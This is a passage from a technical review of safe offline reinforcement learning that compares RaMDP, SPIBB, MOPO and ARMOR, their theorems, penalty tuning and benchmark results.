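They classify the robust MDP as a restricting method, which is hard to defend. It doesn't limit how far a policy may depart from the baseline, it is equivalent to a penalty on the reward, and in the gridworld it failed the same way RaMDP does when κ is too high. It is more useful to compare these methods by what they return when the log is nearly empty. Even RaMDP returns the baseline in that case if it uses its acceptance test.

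### The testers' interest in the outcome

None of these groups was neutral. Laroche and Tachet des Combes, who invented SPIBB, co-wrote all three of the 2019 papers, and each paper presents a SPIBB method as the best. Scholl and colleagues worked at two Munich universities and at Siemens, but they were also proposing their own new versions of Soft-SPIBB, one of which performed best.

The helicopter search shows how such an interest can affect a result without any intent to mislead. The researchers tested SPIBB with 300 runs over a range of thresholds. They tested RaMDP with 75 runs per value, over a range that didn't include the values that work, and reported that they had tried it "without any success". Anyone who read only that paper would conclude that RaMDP can't handle the task. Later papers by some of the same researchers corrected this.

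Simão and colleagues also write that Petrik and colleagues proposed RaMDP "without theoretical grounding", and they describe it as a penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records. That describes the tuned version, whereas the original has a proof of safety. Laroche and colleagues cite the original's theory in their appendix before departing from it.

Other facts make the testers' results more credible. They gave RaMDP the best κ they could find in the gridworld, reported that it led on average, acknowledged that the grid seemed to suit it, and published their code. They also removed the acceptance test, which gave RaMDP its only chance to show an improvement. Most importantly, RaMDP's worst runs were bad in every one of these studies, and the cause is clear. The size of SPIBB's lead is less certain because it depends on tasks and settings that SPIBB's inventors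 chose.

The gridworld, random-MDP and helicopter tasks all give a reward only at the end, so a policy can fail by avoiding the goal. A penalty may work better in tasks with a reward at every step, like the river. Many business problems also have rewards at every step, such as the online shop's weekly profits.

### Choosing κ from a single log

The tuned version has no guarantee, because the proof requires the penalty on each state-action pair to be at least as large as the effect of the model's error there. For the 50-state random MDPs, the theoretical penalty is about 185/√N at δ = 0.1. Scholl and colleagues chose κ = 0.05, which makes the penalty about 3,700 times smaller. Adding the acceptance test to the tuned version wouldn't restore the guarantee, because a policy's penalised return would no longer be a lower bound on its true return.

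A penalty of this size isn't unreasonable as a rule of thumb. In the gridworld, the states that an action can lead to mostly differ in value by about a tenth, so the sampling error in their average value is typically a few hundredths divided by √N. A κ of 0.05 roughly covers this error, which may be why such penalties work well on average. But they don't cover unusually large errors, and a planner that searches a hundred state-action pairs for the best-looking actions will tend to find those errors.

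More data would not close the gap, because the penalty and the typical error both shrink as 1/√N. With a larger log, a failure does less harm, but the penalised return is still not a valid lower bound.

Choosing κ is also a problem. Laroche and colleagues selected 0.003 by training policies with many values of κ and computing their true returns in the simulator. A firm that has only logged data can't do this. If it had an accurate simulator, it could optimise the policy there directly and wouldn't need RaMDP.

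The firm also cannot safely reuse a value of κ tuned elsewhere. The best κ was 0.05 for the random MDPs and 2 for the river, a fortyfold difference, although the largest reward differs only by a factor of about four. In the helicopter task, the chosen κ also changed with the size of the log.

The firm could hold back part of its log and use it to estimate each candidate's return, as HCPI does. But a log contains little evidence about policies that differ much from the baseline, so these estimates vary widely from one log to the next. In the gridworld, HCPI offered the best compromise when Laroche and colleagues required only 10% confidence, and a check at that level gives a manager little assurance.

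SPIBB's threshold also has to be chosen, and the thresholds in these benchmarks were far too low for its theorem to give a useful guarantee. But a poor choice of threshold does less harm than a poor choice of RaMDP's κ. In the gridworld, with logs from the baseline, thresholds from 5 to 100 were all safe, apart from slight losses at the lowest values with ten trajectories. Setting the threshold too high only brings the policy closer to the baseline, whereas a firm that sets κ too high and has no acceptance test gets a policy that avoids the goal.

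## Penalised rewards and baseline comparison with neural network models

Every penalty so far depends on a count of records or a substitute for one. A robot's joint angles or a patient's blood values almost never repeat exactly, so a log rarely has more than one record of each state. Researchers therefore train neural networks to predict the next state from similar recorded ones, and calculate the penalty from the networks' output. Both original ideas now have neural network versions. MOPO penalises the reward, as RaMDP does, and ARMOR maximises the worst-case improvement over a baseline. The theorems for both methods closely resemble those of 2015 and 2016, but the software uses estimates in place of the quantities that the theorems require.

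### RaMDP's theorem without the counts

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO* (short for model-based offline policy optimization), define the penalised reward as

r̃(x,a) = r(x,a) − λ · u(x,a)

Here u(x,a) is an upper bound on the distance between the true and the predicted distribution of the next state. If this is the L1 distance and rewards lie between −Rmax and Rmax, the theory sets λ to γRmax/(1−γ), and the result is RaMDP. The rediscovery seems to have been independent, since the paper's reference list includes neither of the original papers. (An appendix defines the distance as half the L1 distance. With that definition, and rewards that can be negative, the penalty would be half of what the proof requires.)

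The L1 distance is a poor measure of model error for continuous states. If a robot's next position is exactly 1 metre and the model predicts 1.001 metres, the two distributions don't overlap. Their L1 distance is therefore 2, the same as if the model were wrong by a kilometre. In a task without randomness, every imperfect prediction gets the maximum penalty.

Yu and colleagues also give a version that avoids this. It assumes that state values change by at most L per metre, so a prediction that is off by a millimetre changes the next state's value by at most L/1000, and λ becomes γL. But L describes the true values, which nobody knows. Yu and colleagues call the assumption "generally impossible to verify" and prefer the L1 version, although the simulated robots in their main tests move without randomness.

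The main theorem says that the learned policy π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

ρ(π̂,P) ≥ ρ(π,P) − 2λ · ε(π)

where ε(π) is the discounted sum of u along the path that π takes in the learned model. Because it uses the learned model's occupancy, the theorem has the same form as the corrected bound for RaMDP and avoids the error in the printed one.

The theorem limits how far the new policy's return can fall below that of π, whether π is the best policy or the baseline. Yu and colleagues expect the fall below the baseline to be small because the model learned from the baseline's data. But the model would have to be very accurate for the theorem to guarantee this. At γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, an average error of 0.01 along the baseline's path allows a fall of 198, while the best and worst possible returns differ by 200. MOPO also has no acceptance test, so even a valid error bound would not make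 it safe in the strict sense.

### What the software computes

The proof holds only if u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action. The software trains seven networks on the log, each predicting a normal distribution for the next state and reward. The penalty is λ times the largest standard deviation any of them predicts. Yu and colleagues write that this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to work well in practice.

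Predicted spread differs from model error. Suppose a shop's offer succeeds with half of its customers and the log has a million records of it. A well-trained network correctly predicts a wide spread of outcomes, so the offer gets a large penalty even though the model is almost perfect. The opposite failure occurs in the free-trial example, where all four customers who received the renewal notice subscribed. Seven networks trained on those records may all predict a subscription with little spread, although the true rate is one half.

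The measure suits simulated robots better than customers or patients. The robots' movements have no randomness, so any predicted spread reflects a limitation of the networks. Customers and patients behave randomly, so the same penalty would discourage actions whose risks are well known.

An alternative is to measure how much the networks' average predictions differ from one another. This disagreement shrinks when data are plentiful, even if the outcomes are random. It can still miss an error that all the networks share.

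### How closely the estimates track real errors

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared several such estimates with the true prediction error, which they could compute because they had the simulator. They used two simulated robots, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

One test used recorded movements from policies that hadn't produced the training data. The other was closer to what happens during planning:

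1. Train policies in the learned model without any penalty.
2. Keep the five whose return the model overestimates most.
3. Run these policies in the model and record the uncertainty estimate at every step.
4. Repeat each step in the real simulator and measure how far the prediction was off.

The table gives the rank correlation between the estimate and the error. A value of 1 means the estimate ranks all the errors correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

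| Estimate | HalfCheetah, recorded data | HalfCheetah, exploited model | Hopper, recorded data | Hopper, exploited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted spread (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Largest disagreement between two networks | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Spread and disagreement combined | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the log-likelihood | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

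The better estimates are informative, but on HalfCheetah they were clearly weaker on the movements of policies that had exploited the model, which is where a penalty has to work. Good average accuracy isn't enough, because the planner searches for places where the model is too optimistic and the penalty too small.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the estimates could identify the worst 1% of errors. The best estimates ranked a large error above an ordinary one about 93% of the time. But because large errors are rare, most alarms were still false, and the average precision was only about a quarter.

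Even a perfect rank correlation would not be enough to meet the theorem's condition. An estimate that is always a hundredth of the true error has a rank correlation of 1 with it, but isn't an upper bound on it. Only λ can correct the scale, and the right λ can't be determined from the log.

The estimates followed prediction error more closely than distance from the data. A network can predict well in a state unlike any in the log, and MOPO then lets the policy visit that state. SPIBB would copy the baseline there because the log has no records of that state. MOPO can therefore find improvements that a count-based rule excludes, but it may also let the policy visit states where the network's predictions are wrong and its estimated error is low.

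### Scores that depend on λ

The standard test for these methods is D4RL, a public collection of logs, many of them from simulated robots. A score of 0 corresponds to acting at random and 100 to an expert policy. In 2020, MOPO scored higher on ten of twelve logs than behaviour cloning, which trains a network to imitate the log. The cloned policy is a rough stand-in for the baseline, so this comparison is also a rough test of safety.

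MOPO did much worse than cloning on one Hopper log that mixes expert and mediocre data. Cloning scored 111.9, MOPO without its penalty 56.0, and MOPO 23.7. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) argues that MOPO should in theory make only safe changes if its uncertainty is well calibrated and λ is well chosen, but that in practice it often fails to match an expert whose data are in the log. The theoretical claim is stronger than MOPO's theorem, which still allows a loss of 2λ · ε(π_B).

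The choice of λ explains part of the failure. Yu and colleagues mostly tried values of 1 and 5. Lu and colleagues searched more widely and also tuned the type of penalty, the number of networks and the length of the simulated runs. The best λ ranged from 0.21 to 39.08 across the twelve logs. Part of that range reflects different types of penalty, but with a single type the best λ still ranged from 0.99 to 37.28. Tuning raised the average score from 34.2 to 65.2. On the mixed Hopper log, it raised MOPO's score to 105.8, still slightly below cloning.

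A firm with only a log could not have done this tuning. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* states that researchers commonly choose such settings by the policy's final performance in the true environment, and it does the same. Choosing κ poses the same problem, but with fewer settings. Lu and colleagues did test one version that a firm could use, in which a single setting adjusts λ automatically for every log. It scored 49.0 on average.

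The penalty mattered most when the new task differed from the logged one. For two of the tasks below, Yu and colleagues took logs of robots trained to run straight ahead and changed the reward so that one robot had to jump and the other had to run at a 30-degree angle. The table gives average returns.

| Penalty | HalfCheetah, original task | HalfCheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
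| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |
| Largest predicted spread | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Disagreement between networks | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True prediction error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |

On the original task, the penalty made no difference to the average return. On the other two, the policy had to leave the data, and it failed without a penalty. MOPO did worse as the angle increased and the policy had to move further from the data. It did fairly well at 45 degrees, but its return was about the average in the log at 60 degrees and negative at 90.

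These scores are weak evidence of the risk that a single firm would face. Each of MOPO's D4RL scores is an average over six training runs on the same log, with different random starting points for the networks. The runs don't measure how the result would vary from one log to another, which the gridworld benchmarks did with 100,000 logs.

### Failure with a perfect model

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaced the learned model with the true, error-free simulator, so the correct penalty was zero everywhere. All the methods based on such penalties then failed completely on most of the tasks, although MOPO should have found the best policy according to its theorem.

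The theorem assumes that the planner finds the policy with the highest penalised return, but the software doesn't find it. To limit the build-up of errors, the software runs the policy in the model for only a few steps at a time (one or five in most of MOPO's experiments), starting from states in the log. The value of each state depends on the value of the next one. Some states occur only at the end of these short runs, so the training uses their values but never corrects them. If one of these values is too high, the policy learns to head for that state.

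So a larger λ may improve results for a reason unrelated to model error, by keeping the policy away from states with uncorrected values. These uncorrected values also mean that a better model, or a better estimate of its errors, would not be enough to make the theorem apply.

### When penalised values are close to the best achievable

The theory of pessimism covers a case between counts and neural networks. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* only requires the penalty to cover the error in one number per state-action pair, the expected reward plus the next state's estimated value, whereas RaMDP's penalty has to cover the whole L1 distance. If the penalty covers this error for all pairs at every step with probability at least 1−ξ, the learned policy's loss is at most twice the sum of the penalties along the best policy's true path.

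The paper shows how to construct such a penalty for a linear MDP. There, d known numbers, called features, describe each state-action pair, and the expected rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of these features with unknown weights. A shop might use a customer's spending, age and time since the last order. The penalty is

Γ(x,a) = β · √( φᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ )

where φ is the list of features for the pair and Λ is a matrix that adds up the features of all the records. The square root is small if the log has many records with similar features, even if it has none of this exact pair. If every pair has a separate feature of its own, the formula becomes β/√(N+1), a count-based penalty again.

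The paper also proves that nobody can do much better. For any algorithm there is some linear MDP and some log for which the expected loss is at least a constant times the sum of these square roots along the best policy's path. The upper and lower bounds differ by the factor β, which is

β = c · dH · √log(2dHK/ξ)

for K runs of H steps each, where c is an unspecified constant. The method is therefore close to the best achievable, up to a factor that grows with the number of features and steps.

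That factor can be very large. The 25-state grid has 100 state-action pairs, so d is 100 if each pair has its own feature. With 20 steps, 10,000 runs, ξ = 0.1 and c = 1, the penalty is about 9,000/√N, nearly 70 times RaMDP's. The theorem describes how the loss shrinks as data accumulate, not how to set λ. For problems with finitely many states, *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) reviews a tighter penalty that uses the variance estimated from the logged data, as the Maurer–Pontil inequality does.

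A policy can be close to the best achievable and still be worse than the baseline. Applying the same argument to the baseline instead of the best policy still allows a shortfall of up to twice the penalties along the baseline's path. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even when their true value may be high, and a good baseline may go through such a region if a different policy produced the log. The shop can restore strict safety with an acceptance test, since the penalised value is a valid lower bound.

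The theory doesn't extend to MOPO's neural networks because it relies on the features being known in advance, as they are in a linear MDP. A neural network learns its features from the same log that is used to estimate its uncertainty. The paper does extend its results to kernel methods, which can use infinitely many features, but these are also fixed in advance.

### ARMOR: the same model for both policies

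ARMOR, the method in *Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compares the new policy with the baseline within each model. Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues (2023) maximise the worst-case improvement over the baseline, which they call the reference policy. This is the same objective as in robust baseline regret, except for the set of models. They call the approach relative pessimism.

Without counts, a separate error bound for each state-action pair is no longer possible. ARMOR's set instead contains every model whose fit to the whole log is within a margin α of the best model's fit. ARMOR measures fit by the likelihood of the recorded transitions and the error in the predicted rewards.

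The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1−δ, the new policy's true return is at least the reference policy's. It has three conditions:

- The true model is among the models that the network can represent.
- The reference policy is among the policies that the learner can choose.
- The margin α is at least a constant times log(|M|/δ), where |M| is the number of models that the network can represent.

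The proof is the one from 2016, which uses the fact that the reference policy's improvement over itself is zero. Unlike the theorems for SPIBB and MOPO, this theorem allows no shortfall. The logged data can also come from any policy, whereas SPIBB's proof requires data from the baseline.

A small example by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows how ARMOR behaves where there are no data. A robot starts in the middle of five cells in a row. The reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end. The log contains only moves to the left, but the reference policy always goes right. A method that penalises uncertainty would go left, towards the reward recorded in the log. Some models in ARMOR's set have a high reward on the right, and in those models a policy that goes left does much worse than the reference. ARMOR can avoid that shortfall only by going right as well.

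Too much caution also does less harm in ARMOR than with a penalty. If RaMDP's κ is too high and there is no acceptance test, the policy avoids the goal. If ARMOR's α is too high, its set of models is larger than necessary, and its policy moves towards the reference policy. An analyst can therefore choose a large α without risking a policy that performs worse than the reference, a property Bhardwaj and colleagues call robust policy improvement.

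For a neural network, a large enough α may be very large. Take a network with half a million weights, roughly the size of ARMOR's model, and store each weight in 32 bits. The logarithm of the number of possible networks is then about 11 million. If the unspecified constant is 1 and the log has a million transitions, the set has to include models under which a typical recorded transition is more than 60,000 times less likely than under the best-fitting model. A set that wide would leave room for little except copying the reference. (A finer count that treats nearly identical networks as one would give a smaller number.)

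### Baselines that the method can't improve

Bhardwaj and colleagues also prove that if the reference policy is optimal in even one model in the set, no policy has a positive guaranteed improvement over it. This is because no policy can outperform the reference in that model.

This makes a well-designed rule harder to improve than a clumsy one that is optimal in no plausible model. Suppose a shop uses a policy that an analyst computed as the best one in a model of its customers. As long as the log doesn't rule out that model, the method has to keep the policy, even if a change would do better in almost every other model in the set.

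The result also rules out improving a policy by running the method repeatedly. Neither ARMOR's output nor the policy that solves the robust MDP can be improved with the same set of models. Another guaranteed improvement requires new data, or knowledge that removes models from the set.

### An adversary that may be too weak

ARMOR's software can't find the exact worst-case model. The 2016 paper found this problem intractable in general, and neural networks make it no easier. Instead, the software alternates between two training steps. The first adjusts the model and the value estimates to minimise the new policy's estimated performance relative to the reference, with a penalty for fitting the logged data poorly. The second adjusts the policy to do better in that model.

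The improvement in any model the adversary finds is an upper limit on the improvement that can be guaranteed. If the search is incomplete and misses a worse model, the method overestimates what it can guarantee. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the adversary is not strong enough, and the analyst cannot tell from the output whether it was strong enough.

The safety tests of ARMOR used 14 logs from D4RL, with a near-expert policy as the reference. The logs came from other, mostly worse policies, so the reference often took actions that the data didn't cover. ARMOR learned a correction to add to the reference's actions.

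- On all 14 logs, ARMOR was no worse than the reference.
- On 5 of the 14, it was strictly better.

"No worse" here means that the confidence intervals of the two policies overlapped. This standard is lenient because noisier results make an overlap more likely. Still, in 12 of the 14 cases the reference was better than the policy ARMOR learned from the log alone, so access to the reference clearly helped.

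Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran ARMOR as an ordinary offline method, with a policy cloned from the log as the reference. On four logs, its average was more than 5 points below the published score for cloning. Two of these gaps were smaller than the standard deviation of ARMOR's runs, and two were larger. But the published clones were different policies from ARMOR's references, so these cases don't refute the guarantee.

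Average scores on the nine logs the studies share suggest that much of ARMOR's lead over the original MOPO comes from something other than the comparison with a baseline.

| Method | Average score on nine logs |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 31.9 |
| MOPO, original settings | 42.1 |
| MOPO, as tuned by Lu and colleagues | 79.6 |
| ARMOR without the adversarial model | 84.7 |
| ARMOR | 87.6 |

Tuning alone closes most of the gap, although the studies may have used different versions of the logs. ARMOR loses only about 3 points when its model is no longer trained against the policy, a version that has no guarantee. Good averages on D4RL are therefore weak evidence that the adversarial training does what the theorem requires.

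### Results since 2025, and use outside simulators

Papers on newer methods now use the scores from 2020 to 2023 as baselines. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* compares its method with MOPO, ARMOR and ten other cautious model-based methods, seven of them published since 2024. It argues that an explicit penalty or worst case isn't necessary.

Others disagree. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of network that predicts more accurately, and reports state-of-the-art results on D4RL. It found that a suitable penalty was still crucial for training a robust policy, despite the lower prediction error.

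The choice of benchmark is also changing. *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reran MOPO and two of its successors on D4RL and on NeoRL, a collection designed to resemble real records. A cautious policy produced NeoRL's logs, so they are small and cover few alternatives. A firm's records are much more like these than like a D4RL log from a robot that is still learning. But these studies, too, rank methods by average score, which can't show how often a method falls below the baseline.

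None of the studies described here documents a deployed system that relied on a guarantee of improvement over a baseline. In 2023, Bhardwaj and colleagues wrote that offline reinforcement learning had not been widely adopted outside academic research, and suggested that an important reason was the risk of making an existing system worse.

The work closest to deployment is on physical robots. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO, a training method that limits how much the policy changes at each update. The aim is to train a controller from recorded data and run it on a real robot. The penalty is again an estimate of uncertainty, so MOPO's lower bound doesn't apply to the resulting controller.
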